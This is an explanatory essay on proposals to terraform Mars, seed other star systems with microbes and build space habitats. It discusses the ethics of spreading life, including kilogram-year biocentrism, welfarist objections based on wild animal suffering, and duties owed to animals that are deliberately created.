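DeBenedictis, Kite and colleagues (2025), in *The case for Mars terraforming research*, argue for finding out what is possible before anyone decides whether to terraform Mars. They want laboratory tests, better climate models and small, reversible trials on the planet. They also describe three phases that a full project might follow. In the first, engineers would warm Mars by 30°C, which the researchers think could happen well within a century. In the second, hardy microbes would spread through the warmest and wettest places, followed by algae and plants. The third would bring thicker air, more oxygen and perhaps trees, "but not necessarily animal life".

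Finding suitable microbes would also be difficult. Martian soil is salty and full of perchlorates, which are toxic to many organisms, and the surface gets strong ultraviolet light. Some microbes on Earth can grow at −12°C, and others can grow at a pressure of 7 millibars or in very salty water. But Kite and colleagues know of none that could grow in open Martian soil with all these stresses at once, so someone would have to engineer one. At a 2025 workshop called Green Mars, described in *An Introduction to Mars Terraforming* (2025), most participants thought that people could both warm Mars and cover it with photosynthetic life in perhaps less than a century. Since they chose to attend a workshop with that name, they were probably more hopeful than most planetary scientists.

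Producing oxygen takes much longer. DeBenedictis and colleagues estimate that photosynthesis alone would take millennia to produce 100 millibars. Each millibar of pressure on Mars requires 3.9 trillion tonnes of gas. Turyshev finds no credible way to make the open air breathable without centuries of planetary-scale industry.

| Pressure in millibars | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| 6 | Mars today |
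| 15 | The most that the polar carbon dioxide ice could provide |
| 20 | Jakosky and Edwards's realistic limit for carbon dioxide |
| 63 | Water no longer boils at human body temperature, so people could do without pressure suits |
| 100, nearly all oxygen | The target of DeBenedictis and colleagues |
| 710 | One of Turyshev's examples of Earth-like air, with 210 of oxygen and 500 of nitrogen |

DeBenedictis and colleagues seem optimistic in thinking that people could breathe the 100-millibar atmosphere. Water vapour takes up about 63 millibars in warm human lungs whatever the pressure outside, which would leave less than 40 for oxygen and carbon dioxide together. At sea level on Earth, the lungs contain about 130 millibars of oxygen alone. In a beetle or frog with a body temperature of 10°C, water vapour would take up only about 12 millibars, leaving much more room for oxygen. The animal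 would still have to avoid drying out and freezing at night. But small, cold-blooded animals might be able to live outdoors on Mars long before people could, and these animals have the most surplus young.

Animals such as beetles would not evolve from microbes within a few thousand years, so people would have to bring them from Earth and release them. That decision could come generations after the decision to warm the planet.

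Animals could live indoors much sooner. DeBenedictis and colleagues estimate that plants or machines could fill a dome 100 metres tall with 100 millibars of oxygen in a year or two. Settlers who wanted to breathe the air would presumably add more gas, and could then keep fish or hens in their first decade.

### Sending microbes to other stars

Claudius Gros, a physicist at Goethe University Frankfurt, has the most detailed plan for directed panspermia, which he calls the Genesis Project. *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (Gros, 2016) proposes seeding planets that will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, or perhaps two billion. That may be too short for complex life to evolve there unaided, so Gros wants to give evolution a head start.

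The probe would weigh very little and carry a thin, reflective sail. Powerful lasers on Earth or in orbit would accelerate it by shining on the sail. Gros expects the trip to a planet within 100 light years to take at least 1,000 to 10,000 years, so a probe going the full distance would travel at 1% to 10% of the speed of light. The Voyager spacecraft would need almost two million years to go as far at their present speed.

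Lasers in our solar system can't stop the probe when it reaches its destination. Gros suggests braking with a magnetic sail, a loop of current whose magnetic field creates drag against the thin gas between the stars. An electric sail does much the same with charged wires. Both brake slowly, which would be a drawback for a scientific mission, but a delay of a few thousand years hardly matters for a project that depends on evolution.

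The probe could carry a database of genomes and a small robotic laboratory instead of living microbes. It would study the planet from orbit, then build a mixture of bacteria and more complex single-celled organisms to suit the conditions. A miniature railgun would fire them backwards in tiny capsules, which would lose speed and fall into the atmosphere. Gros thinks the probe might continue for centuries, adjusting the mixture as it went. He expects ecological disasters at first, such as runaway growth of algae, and then a stable ecosystem within a few thousand years.

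Engineers have demonstrated only parts of this. The Japanese spacecraft IKAROS flew on a sail pushed by sunlight. Kite and colleagues propose a test in which light would change a sail's speed by a record one kilometre a second, but one percent of the speed of light is 3,000 kilometres a second. The laboratory is also a long way off. Gros cites the first bacterium with a synthetic genome, from 2010, but the researchers had to put that genome into an existing cell. A probe would have to make the cell too, after thousands of years in space.

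Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* (2022) describes a cruder method. Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden proposed putting microbes into a comet that is already leaving the solar system. Ice would shield them from radiation, and they might remain viable for tens of millions of years or more. When the comet passes another star, it sheds dust grains that can drift down into a planet's air without burning up. This method needs no lasers, sails or brakes, but a comet takes 100,000 to a million years to pass near another star, and its path after that is almost impossible to predict.

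The journey would still be the quick part. Gros sets out how long the main steps took on Earth.

| Step on Earth | Millions of years ago |
|---|---|
| Simple microbes are well established | 3,500 |
| Oxygen first builds up in the air | 2,400 to 2,300 |
| Complex cells, the kind that make up animals and plants | 1,900 to 1,700 |
| Most major groups of animals appear | 540 to 520 |

Gros estimates that sending complex cells would skip roughly the first three billion years of Earth's history. But after such cells appeared on Earth, more than a billion years passed before animals became common. Gros thinks animals had to wait for a second rise in oxygen, whose cause nobody understands. Rocks absorb oxygen as they rust, and on Earth, rocks and other sinks have absorbed about 97% of the oxygen that living things have produced. On a planet whose rocks had already rusted, oxygen might build up in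 10 million to 100 million years, but on most planets Gros expects it to build up only after a few billion years, "if at all". In that case, many of the briefly habitable planets he proposes to target would become uninhabitable before any animals evolved.

The wait could be shorter on planets that already have oxygen in their air. In a follow-up paper, *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019), Gros considered lifeless planets of this kind around small, dim stars. Complex cells would still have to evolve into animals with nervous systems, and nobody knows how long that takes when oxygen is plentiful, though tens of millions of years would be fast.

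The decision to launch could come much earlier than this suggests. Sivula points out that seeding might be possible before large-scale settlement because it doesn't require keeping people alive in space, and he wrote in 2022 that a tiny probe might set off for a nearby star within a generation. Gros intends his craft for a "launch-and-forget" mission. Within a single lifetime, a few people could therefore commit a planet to hundreds of millions of years of evolution. They would need money, though, and Gros concedes that societies rarely pay for projects whose rewards are centuries away.

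### Building habitats in space

In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined a hollow sphere in space, about 16 kilometres across, with 20,000 or 30,000 people inside. It did not spin, so they would have been weightless. In the 1970s the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill designed habitats that rotate, which presses people against the inner wall as if by gravity. One was a smaller version of Bernal's sphere, about 500 metres across, which would hold 10,000 people and turn about twice a minute.

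O'Neill's largest design was a pair of cylinders, each 32 kilometres long and 6.4 kilometres wide. Each cylinder rotates once in just under two minutes. Inside, three long valleys alternate with three long windows, and mirrors outside reflect sunlight through the glass. Each cylinder has about 320 square kilometres of land. Matching the surface area of Mars would take about 450,000 cylinders, so a few habitats could hold only a tiny fraction of the animals on a living planet.

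Most of the material for O'Neill's space colonies would come from the Moon, where low gravity makes launching easier. In 1974, O'Neill thought a first small colony could be ready by 1988. Nobody has built one, and the International Space Station, which usually houses seven people, still depends on supplies from Earth.

The best-known test of a sealed ecosystem was Biosphere 2, a set of greenhouses in Arizona covering a little over a hectare, with its own small rainforest and ocean. Eight people lived there from 1991 to 1993. Oxygen fell so far that the managers had to pump more in. Kite and colleagues note that the building's concrete had indirectly drawn it down. According to the scientists Joel Cohen and David Tilman, 19 of the 25 vertebrate species and all the pollinators died out, while ants swarmed everywhere, so a habitat may end up with different wildlife from what its designers chose.

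A space habitat does not need free-living animals. Wheat and rice don't need insect pollination, and potatoes grow from tubers. People or machines can pollinate fruit crops, microbes can break down waste, and plants or machines can supply oxygen. People would bring animals because they wanted them for food, for company or to make walks more pleasant. O'Neill wanted animals in space habitats, and suggested that the habitats could become havens for birds and other animals endangered on Earth.

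Sentient animals could live in a space habitat with a park from its first year. Keepers could limit the animals' numbers, treat their diseases and keep parasites out. They could also leave insects out of the woodland. A release of flies and beetles would be hard to reverse on a planet, but the managers of a habitat could move the people out and let the air go cold to kill the insects, grim as that would be.

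### Plans in late 2026

Current plans mostly involve sending people to other worlds. *What We Could Lose Trying to Make Mars Habitable* (Koeppel, Roelofs and colleagues, 2026) reports that SpaceX is developing its Starship rocket explicitly to make Mars settlement possible. NASA's Mars plan for 2024 to 2044 aims to find out whether the planet ever had life, understand its climate and geology, and prepare for human visits. Terraforming is not one of its aims. The United States, China and private companies also plan to land people on the Moon by 2030.

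Kite and colleagues expect the first people on Mars to live much as people do in Antarctica, in bases that depend on supplies from home. Some plants and animals would probably come along. Italy's space agency has booked a plant experiment on the first SpaceX landing on Mars. In 2025 the US National Academies recommended that early human missions test a small ecosystem of people, plants, animals and microbes, and study how animals breed over several generations in low gravity. These animals would live indoors under close observation.

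Work towards an open biosphere is at a much earlier stage. It consists mainly of computer models, laboratory tests and workshops, some privately funded. In the roadmap by Kite and colleagues, the first particle release on Mars would be about 100 grams, less than a full-scale system would emit in a thousandth of a second. They think introducing life to bare Martian soil is at least decades away, and they describe no plan to release animals.

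Koeppel and colleagues oppose warming Mars, arguing that it would destroy up to 30 million years of climate records in the polar ice, and perhaps traces of Martian life, within a few years. Kite and colleagues cite a model in which buried ice survives the warming, but they agree that the search for life should come before any warming. That search alone could delay bringing Earth-like life to Mars by decades.

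### How much time could advanced AI save?

AI could probably save the most time on design and construction. It might find better particles or engineer the missing microbe, and it could run factories where few people live. Kite and colleagues say that Mars factories would need robots much more advanced than those now standard on Earth. On a much smaller scale, a language model has already planned a 400-metre drive for a NASA rover.

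The largest savings would come from factories that build more factories. Kite and colleagues estimate that making enough carbon particles to warm Mars by 35°C would take about 5 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. A Martian industry that began with one megawatt and doubled every two years would reach that level in about 25 years. Metal particles would suit a biosphere better, because carbon ones also absorb sunlight that plants need.

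Oxygen has a firmer limit, because splitting water takes a minimum amount of energy however clever the machine. Turyshev's formula gives the average power needed to make 100 millibars of oxygen:

| Time allowed | Minimum power | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 180 terawatts | About nine times humanity's present energy use |
| 100 years | 1,800 terawatts | About 11% of the sunlight that Mars absorbs |
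| 10 years | 18,000 terawatts | More than all the sunlight that Mars absorbs |

The same growing industry would take about 60 years to reach 1,800 terawatts, and then a century to make the oxygen. On these very generous assumptions, beetles could be living outdoors on Mars within about two centuries instead of several thousand years. Real machines waste energy, and the rocks would absorb some of the oxygen, so it would probably take longer.

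AI could speed up the development of a probe for directed panspermia, and Gros's proposal already relies on AI once the probe arrives. A probe 100 light years away would have to wait 200 years for an answer from Earth, so its onboard computer would have to decide whether to release the microbes. AI can't make the probe travel faster than light or speed up evolution on a planet where it doesn't intervene.

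Evolution might be unnecessary, however, because a machine that can build a microbe from a stored genome might one day build a fertilized frog egg, and a larger group of machines could first make the pond and the air. The wait for animals would then shrink from hundreds of millions of years to the length of the journey plus a few centuries of work. This is one reason to share Tomasik's doubt that a civilization able to seed distant planets would send only microbes. Unlike animals on one of Gros's planets, the frogs would also have machines nearby that could look after them.

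## Why do some people want to spread life?

A probe that seeded a planet 100 light years away would give its senders no land, and no news from it would reach them in their lifetimes. Gros accepts this and writes that the Genesis Project is not primarily for human benefit. He wants to spread life mainly because he thinks it is valuable in itself. In a remark that Tomasik quotes, Gros said "I think life is beautiful" and that we should let it flourish even if we never see the result. He added that the project would give humans a chance to leave a legacy.

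Many of Gros's target planets will eventually become uninhabitable, and he asks whether it is right to bring life to a place where it must end. He answers that death is as much a part of the life cycle as birth. Most people would say the same about a human life, so this is a reasonable answer to his question. But it doesn't address the worry about what happens to wild animals before the biosphere ends.

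Another of Gros's remarks fits poorly with his motive. When discussing planets that might already have microbes, he points out that people don't generally argue for protecting microbes on Earth. We kill them without regret whenever we cook or clean. If microbes matter so little here, a planet covered with them can't have much value, and most of that value must lie in what they might become. Gros hopes for complex life, including animals, which may be able to suffer.

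### Mautner's kilogram-years

Since the 1970s, the chemist Michael Mautner has proposed seeding other solar systems with life, and he has developed an ethical theory to justify it. In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), he starts from a pattern that all known cells share: genes carry the instructions for proteins, and proteins help copy the genes. His biotic ethics values this pattern for itself. Panbiotic ethics adds the aim of spreading it as widely and for as long as possible.

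Mautner cares more about preserving the pattern in which genes and proteins reproduce each other than about any particular species. He would let humans evolve into something else and engineers add new building blocks to DNA, as long as that pattern continued. He would not let robots replace us, because that would eliminate biological life, and he wants biological brains to stay in control. His principles imply that an AI takeover that left no living cells would be a disaster, no matter how happy the machines were.

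He also proposes a way to measure success. If *B*(*t*) is the total mass of living things at time *t*, the aim is to maximize

∫ *B*(*t*) d*t*,

which is living mass added up over time, in kilogram-years. A two-kilogram hen that lives for three years contributes six kilogram-years, and so does six kilograms of pond scum that lasts for one year. Mautner estimates that material from asteroids could support 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> kilograms of living things. Over the five billion years that he gives the Solar System, that comes to 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> kilogram-years.

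Under Mautner's formula, ten times the mass of life for a tenth of the time would score the same. He says he would prefer a smaller population that lasts to a huge one that soon dies out, but this does not follow from his formula. He also writes that the quality of future life matters and that we may wish to maximize conscious life. The formula includes neither, so starving animals score as well as contented ones of the same total weight.

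Mautner grants that all ethics are subjective but thinks science can support his. He notes that all life on Earth seems to descend from a common ancestor, and that people feel closer to a cactus than to a rock. His boldest argument assumes that if two things are identical in everything we can observe, they are the same. Organisms behave just as they would if they were trying to survive and multiply, so he concludes that survival and multiplication are in effect the purpose of all organisms, including humans.

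Tomasik replies that "the purpose of life" can mean either what living things collectively bring about or what a person should aim for. Mautner argues for a purpose in the first sense and draws a conclusion about the second. But a woman who decides not to have children isn't necessarily making a mistake, even though she goes against the tendency that produced all her ancestors.

This reply defeats the argument about purpose, but one can still hold Mautner's ethics without that argument. Someone may judge that a universe with more life is better, just as a utilitarian judges that happiness is good. Feeling kinship with a cactus gives some support to that judgment, but falls far short of justifying a desire to maximize the total mass of living things.

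### Sivula's favourable case

Sivula gives a more careful argument that does not depend on life having a purpose. He calls it the favourable case, and it has four premises:

1. Life could last far longer elsewhere. Earth can sustain life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but a new star like the Sun could support it for at least six billion, and some small red stars shine for trillions.
2. Life is valuable in itself, or at least it is better that life exists than that it doesn't.
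3. Life may be rare in our galaxy.
4. Humanity may not survive long enough to send life later. Sivula cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance that humanity will not survive the next century at one in six.

He concludes that humanity has a prima facie duty, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it, to spread life to other solar systems. The third premise doesn't require confidence that we are alone, because even a modest chance that the galaxy is otherwise dead could justify the effort if keeping life going in such a galaxy would be enormously valuable. The fourth premise makes the project urgent, since a species that was sure to survive could put it off for a million years.

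Sivula supports the second premise by adapting a thought experiment that the philosopher Richard Routley published in 1973. The last person on Earth knows that every other living thing will die painlessly after she does. She could save some fragments of life with a fair amount of effort, but she decides not to bother. She harms no human, since none are left. Sivula expects most people to think the last person did something wrong, which would mean they value life for more than its usefulness to people.

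The story leaves out how the rescued organisms would fare. Most readers probably picture something like songbirds in an oak wood. Suppose instead that she could save only a kind of animal that would go hungry generation after generation. Many people who blamed her for abandoning the songbirds would forgive her for abandoning these animals, which suggests that their blame was partly about welfare. If she could save only bacteria, welfare would not be at issue, so people who still blamed her must value life itself.

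Sivula also considers the view that we should look after the life that exists but have no reason to add more. He replies that anyone who holds it must think a world where life ends in 6,000 years is just as good as one where it lasts 6 billion. People who are unsure might believe that more life is always better, that each addition is worth less than the one before, or that extra life makes no difference. Seeding a planet makes things better on the first two views and wastes some money on the third, so it looks like a good bet. This leaves out the possibility that extra life could make things worse. Sivula sets that aside at this stage by assuming that all else is equal, which people worried about wild animals deny.

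### Who should want to seed planets?

The case for spreading life assumes particular answers to two questions: what has value for its own sake, and how common life is. Sivula considers three answers to each question, in every combination. The three answers about value are anthropocentrism, which holds that only humans have value in themselves; strong biocentrism, which holds that all living things do; and weak biocentrism, which holds that only some living things do.

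| | Life is rare | Only simple life is common | Complex life is common too |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropocentrism** | Little reason to seed | Little reason to seed | Little reason to seed |
| **Weak biocentrism** | Seed, aiming for the kind of life that has value | Seed, and give evolution a head start | Little reason to seed, unless life from Earth is special |
| **Strong biocentrism** | Very strong reason to seed | Depends on whether more life or more variety is better | Depends on whether more life or more variety is better |

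The top row is the same throughout because distant microbes do little for humans, who would gain more from protecting themselves against extinction. Sivula acknowledges that people might still spread microbes as a challenge or to feel less alone in the universe. The exception in the second row is originism, the view that life sharing our ancestry has special value. An originist would have a reason to send Earth's microbes even into a galaxy already full of life.

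Some environmental philosophers value whole ecosystems more than individual organisms, and Sivula finds that their views give reasons both for and against seeding other planets with life. Seeding would create new ecosystems. But Holmes Rolston argued that a lifeless planet such as Jupiter also deserves respect as one of nature's achievements, and other philosophers doubt that a manufactured ecosystem has the value of a natural one. Sivula, however, would be surprised if people thought less of Earth's forests after learning that aliens had sent the first microbes here.

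Sivula advises waiting because of two possible harms that the table leaves out. Without them, uncertainty would favour going ahead, since a mission mostly just wastes resources in the cells that don't favour seeding. The first harm is that a mission might destroy life already on the planet, though engineers could reduce that risk by choosing very young planets or having the probe look for life before it releases anything. The second is suffering that could last billions of years. Sivula sees no technical fix for it yet, and he wants research on whether suffering prevails in nature on Earth, whether it would on a seeded planet, and whether senders could make that less likely.

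Waiting conflicts with his fourth premise, since humanity might die out first. How much this risk matters depends on what the research would reveal. Suppose the good and bad outcomes would be equally large, a century of research would reveal which to expect, and humanity has a five-in-six chance of surviving that century. Waiting is then the better choice for anyone less than 86% sure that seeding would turn out well. If the research would reveal nothing, waiting has no such advantage. Biologists can't discover whether life has value in itself, though they may learn a lot about tadpoles in a century.

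*Essays in space ethics*, Sivula's doctoral dissertation (2025), gives two reasons for seeding planets with life. One is to create a great deal of value efficiently. The other is to conserve something valuable that will otherwise end. Conservation is the easier reason to accept, because it doesn't require believing that more life is always better, and a few lasting biospheres might be enough. Sivula also considers the objections that a seeded biosphere would be unnatural and that lifeless places have their own value. He thinks both matter less than the risks of harming alien life and spreading suffering, and he still calls for caution.

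In the same year, he and Gros were among the 17 scientists, philosophers and others who signed *A Call to Address Humanity's Cosmic Footprint* (Normier, Boujibar and colleagues, 2025). The signatories ask whether humans have a responsibility to spread life or to prevent its spread, and urge governments and companies to keep a public register of human impacts beyond Earth. The letter takes no side on whether to seed planets.

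### Owe's new Earths

The environmental philosopher Andrea Owe wants to send much more than microbes into space. *Greening the Universe* (Owe, 2022) defends ecocentrism, the view that Earth's whole living system and its continuing history have the highest value. She thinks humans, as part of that system, have a special responsibility because no other species can carry the system beyond Earth.

Owe gives three reasons to spread life beyond Earth. A living system on several worlds could survive a catastrophe on one of them if the others didn't depend on it for supplies. She also argues that living things matter equally wherever and whenever they exist, so a future spread over many worlds and billions of years could contain far more value than Earth alone. Finally, she says we should want life to flourish as well as survive. She thinks that sending microbes might keep life going, but that a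 rich variety of life needs a complete environment from the start. She would therefore terraform planets or, perhaps better, build large habitats that imitate Earth's ecosystems. Habitats could move away from danger, and building them would leave existing planets alone.

Owe's plan is more attractive than Mautner's to people who value forests more than biomass. It would also bring animals much sooner, because a copy of a living Earth presumably includes them. Owe values the wellbeing of individual organisms too, and she lists minimizing suffering among the challenges for people who design new Earths, but she does not explain how they would do it.

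The difficulty is greater than Owe's brief mention of it suggests. She writes that the needs and interests of all parties in an ecosystem must be met to a roughly equal extent. A bullfrog pond might meet this standard if the parties are species, since the frogs, herons and pondweed all persist, but it can't if they are individuals, because thousands of tadpoles die for each one that grows up. Owe also suspects that much of the natural world, perhaps all of it, is sentient. If so, a new forest would give her more wellbeing to promote, but seedlings dying in the shade might also suffer.

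### The case from happy animals

A welfarist can want to spread life without valuing life itself. If wild animals have good lives on balance, as Browning and Veit's arguments suggest they may, a planet full of them would contain a great deal of happiness. More would accumulate every year the animals survived, which could be a very long time, since animals have lasted roughly 500 million years on Earth so far. A classical utilitarian would regard that total as an excellent reason to send them.

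This is a form of longtermism, the view that influencing the far future for the better is a moral priority. Longtermists have mostly focused on future people. Gary O'Brien's *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism* (2024) argues that they should also consider animals, because animals are numerous, can suffer, and have futures we can affect. Sivula (2025), in *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value*, agrees with much of this and wants longtermists to consider ecosystems and all forms of life too. These concerns can conflict if most animals on a planet are miserable, since concern for the animals would favour ending or changing their ecosystem, while concern for ecosystems would favour keeping it.

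If the happy planet's yearly surplus turned out to be a deficit of the same size, the total harm would be 500 million units. A welfarist would therefore be more selective than Mautner about which organisms to send. Box turtles, which lay few eggs, would be a safer choice than bullfrogs, and either would be more predictable than microbes left to evolve.

### Can the existence of life outweigh suffering?

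In the earlier example of a planet with 90 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, a welfarist would judge the planet solely by its total of minus 10. Coral reefs and a million species would make no difference unless they affected how somebody's life goes.

A biocentrist who cares only about the existence of living things would approve of the planet even if the suffering were 1,000. Mautner comes close to this position. He calls a danger to all life an infinite risk that no finite cause could justify, so no finite amount of suffering could justify letting life end.

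Pluralists think both welfare and the existence of life matter, so they have to decide how much each counts. Suppose the welfare of the animals in a new biosphere totals minus 10 units. The planet's overall value is then plus 40 if the biosphere is worth 50 units apart from their welfare, but minus 5 if it is worth only 5. Nobody has proposed a method for setting this value, and Sivula notes that only someone who sets it very high could use it to answer the worry about suffering.

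The pluralist's answer also depends on how many planets have already been seeded. One view Sivula mentions is that each addition of life is worth less than the one before. Suppose the first new biosphere is worth 50 units, the second 25, the third 12.5 and the fourth 6.25, while each brings 10 units of net suffering. A pluralist who held this view would seed three planets and stop. Saving life from disappearing altogether could therefore justify the suffering on a few planets, but not the suffering that would come from spreading life across the galaxy.

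It is hard to test whether life has any value apart from welfare, because people rarely think about one without the other. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell asks whether we would rather create a world with life or one without, and which of the two we would rather destroy. He expects most people to create the living world and destroy the lifeless one. They may, but perhaps because they imagine a pleasant place that somebody could visit. A stricter test would compare bare rock with a planet of moss that no sentient creature will ever live on or see. Some people would still prefer the moss. A welfarist would ask whom the moss benefits, and a biocentrist would answer that it can be worth having without benefiting anyone else.

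Someone might prefer the moss to bare rock but not if creating it meant a year of agony for one dog. That person values life apart from welfare, but not enough to accept a planet on which billions of animals have bad lives. Anyone who would accept the dog's agony for the sake of the moss values life itself much more strongly, and that view is probably less common.

Biocentrists also have to say what they value about living things. If they value existence, early deaths matter little as long as something else soon grows in the same place. If they value flourishing, most living things fall short, even among species that can't feel. An oak may drop thousands of acorns, and in a stable forest only one of them on average grows into a tree that replaces it. A biocentrist who cares about the other acorns has a problem much like that of a welfarist who worries about tadpoles, most of which die young.

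Some of these people could also agree on the moss planet. A strong biocentrist would welcome it, and a welfarist would object only to the cost. Senders could aim for something similar by choosing planets that will stay habitable for only a few hundred million more years and sending only bacteria, without the complex cells that Gros wants to include. On Earth, evolution took far longer than that to get from bacteria to animals. The plan would disappoint Gros, Owe and any weak biocentrist who values only sentient life, because animals are a large part of what they hope for.

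## Is it wrong to create animals whose lives may go badly?

People who created a planet of moss would probably owe the moss nothing, because moss, unlike animals, can't feel how its life goes. Couples who have a child take on duties to it, and most people would say that a dog breeder takes on duties to the puppies. Gary O'Brien argues in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* that people who seed a planet with life would have similar duties to any sentient animals that evolve there, but no way to fulfil them.

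O'Brien talked to Gros and Mautner about their proposals while writing the paper. Its main argument is that a mission would do more harm than good because suffering prevails in nature. The argument about duties comes afterwards and is separate. It goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who deliberately creates a sentient being owes it "a reasonable chance of flourishing".
2. People who seed a planet in the hope that animals will evolve there are deliberately creating those animals.
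3. Most of the animals will probably die young, and the senders will be too far away, and dead for too long, to help them.
4. So the senders can't give their creations what they owe them, and they shouldn't launch.

Someone might object to step 2 that the senders would supply only microbes and evolution would create the animals. This objection is weak in Gros's case because he wants to include complex cells to give animals a better chance of evolving, so he could foresee that they might. A space agency could also carry bacteria to another world accidentally. O'Brien (2024) counts such accidents among the ways people could spread wild animal suffering, because nobody can remove all the microbes from an astronaut. The agency would be at fault for carelessness, but it is less clear that it would owe the animals what a deliberate creator owes them.

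### A duty to each animal

Suppose that 1,000 tadpoles on the seeded planet become sentient. Of these, 998 die young and suffer one unit each, while the two that grow up enjoy 600 units of happiness each. Happiness exceeds suffering by 202 units, so a classical utilitarian would approve. By O'Brien's standard, the senders have still done wrong, because each tadpole began with only a one-in-500 chance of growing up. They owed each tadpole a decent chance, and making one happy doesn't make up for failing another.

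The argument therefore doesn't require that total suffering outweighs total happiness. Browning and Veit could be right that a few long, pleasant lives outweigh many short, bad ones, and step 4 would still follow. But the argument does depend on some biological facts. If only ten tadpoles became sentient and two of them survived to adulthood, each would have a one-in-five chance of doing so, which is much harder to call unreasonable. Also, a tadpole that died quickly and painlessly would have missed out on flourishing but wouldn't have suffered, and one might doubt that anyone had treated it badly.

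Much depends on how good a chance must be to count as reasonable. In *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, Vallentyne (2002) defends a low standard for human parents. He argues that the only special duty they owe their children is to make sure that the children's prospects are not negative, meaning that their lives should be worth living. The tadpoles in the example might meet this standard. If a tadpole's prospects are the average of everything that might happen to it, they are slightly positive, at about 0.2 units. When all the young start with the same prospects, this test gives the same answer as adding up the welfare of the whole clutch, so someone who adopts it still has to settle whether suffering outweighs happiness.

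*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* defends a higher standard. Animals can't consent to the risks of existing, have no easy way to end their existence once they are born, and can't choose who will raise them. The draft also mentions Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city where most people's happiness depends on the endless misery of one child. Many readers think it would be wrong to create such a city even though it would contain far more happiness than suffering, so they are judging it by more than the total.

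A high standard could rule out the bullfrog planet without condemning ordinary parents. For most of history, perhaps half of all children died before they grew up, and few people think their parents did wrong by having them. But a one-in-two chance of growing up is much better than one in 500. Those parents also fed and nursed their children, which the senders of a probe could not do.

### Does seeding wrong anyone in particular?

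When a probe launches, nobody can say which animals it will harm, but that alone does not excuse the harm. If a factory's owners bury poison that injures a child fifty years later, they have wronged that child, even though she did not exist when they buried it.

The harder objection is the nonidentity problem. The injured child would have been healthy if the owners had not buried the poison, but a tadpole on the seeded planet would never have existed without the probe. If its life is worth living, the launch hasn't made it worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes the puzzle as whether an act can be wrong if it makes things worse for no one who ever exists.

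The objection has little force for an animal whose life is bad overall, because we can say that such a life is bad for the animal without comparing it to never having existed. If the tadpoles that die young feel pain and little else, most of the animals on the bullfrog planet have such lives.

For animals with lives worth living, the best reply is that people can wrong others without making them worse off. Suppose a breeder produces flat-faced dogs because buyers like the look. One of them struggles to breathe all its life, but it enjoys its walks and meals, and on balance its life is worth living. A healthier puppy would have been a different dog, so the breeder hasn't made this one worse off. Many people would still say the breeder treated it badly. Those who disagree will probably also reject step 1, since the duty in that step requires more than ensuring that an animal's life is worth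 living.

*Wild animal suffering and human responsibility*, a thesis, argues that the nonidentity problem affects the strength and kind of reasons we have to intervene in nature. For example, kindness may give people a reason to help a starving rabbit in Spain, where rabbits have always lived. A starving rabbit in Australia exists because settlers released its ancestors there, partly to hunt them. The settlers could have foreseen that many would starve, and neither the rabbits nor the foxes that eat them can be morally responsible for what happens. If the settlers were responsible, they owed the rabbits more than kindness. People who seed a planet would be in a similar position, except that their animals might not appear for hundreds of millions of years.

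The blog Centauri Dreams raises a simpler objection, that all life involves suffering and yet we choose it for ourselves. But people who make that choice have already survived childhood and are deciding whether to continue their own lives. Their choice is weak evidence about whether we should create animals, most of which will die young.

### Would the duty also forbid rewilding?

If deliberately creating animals brings duties, some conservation work on Earth might violate those duties too. For example, stocking trout in a mountain lake that has never had fish would lead to thousands of young fish dying early every year, much like the tadpoles on the bullfrog planet.

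The draft accepts part of this implication. Its arguments also count against spreading wild ecosystems to places on Earth that now have little life, such as deserts, polar regions and ocean dead zones. Being on another planet makes no moral difference in itself, though it may matter in practice because people would have less control there. The draft leaves open whether the same arguments apply to restoring wild ecosystems (rewilding).

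A site for rewilding usually has wild animals already, while a lifeless planet would have none if left alone. A wheat field contains mice, beetles and worms, and turning it into a wood replaces some of them with other animals. Someone could therefore oppose seeding planets and stocking empty lakes but support turning the field into a wood, if the animals there would have a better chance of a good life than those in the field. Rewilding would look worse if it replaced a few mice with many frogs.

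It is hard to say exactly which actions create the duty. Almost any large-scale human action, such as building a road or vaccinating foxes, changes which animals mate and therefore which animals exist later. If every such change created a duty to the new animals, people would soon owe most of the world's wildlife a reasonable chance of flourishing, which they couldn't provide. A defender of O'Brien's argument could limit the full duty to people who deliberately add animals where there would otherwise be few or none. This limit seems reasonable, but it still rules out stocking the lake. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt step 1.

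### The logger argument

If life in the wild is so bad that we shouldn't create more of it, perhaps we should also get rid of the wildlife that already exists. Most people find that idea appalling, and some conclude that the objection to spreading wildlife must be mistaken. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* calls this the logger argument, after the "logic of the logger", a phrase the philosophers Tyler John and Jeff Sebo use for the idea that we should destroy wild animals' habitats for the animals' own good. The draft, which has no known published version, says that people often make the argument in conversation but that nobody seems to have made it in exactly this form in the academic literature.

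The draft replies that someone can condemn conceiving a child intending to abandon it and still not want to kill orphans. Killing an animal differs from refusing to create one because an existing animal usually tries to avoid death, while an animal that never exists has no interest in avoiding it. John and Sebo add that exterminating animals would badly affect people's own beliefs, values and practices.

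This is a good reply for people who think killing is wrong in itself. It is less useful to a strict welfarist who believes that suffering outweighs happiness in nature and always will. On that view, a painless end to all wild animals would be an improvement, and the reasons against it are practical, such as the chance that the belief is wrong. *Wild animal suffering and human responsibility* lists the deliberate destruction of wild animal habitats among the positions in the debate, citing Tomasik.

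Another version of the logger argument involves no killing. People could sterilize every frog in a pond and let the last ones die of old age. If it is wrong to create tadpoles with poor prospects, it might seem right to prevent frogs from creating them, and the distinction between killing and refusing to create doesn't resolve this. The argument from duty is a better reply, because the duty belongs to whoever creates the animals. People didn't create the tadpoles in a natural pond, so they don't violate the duty by leaving the frogs alone.

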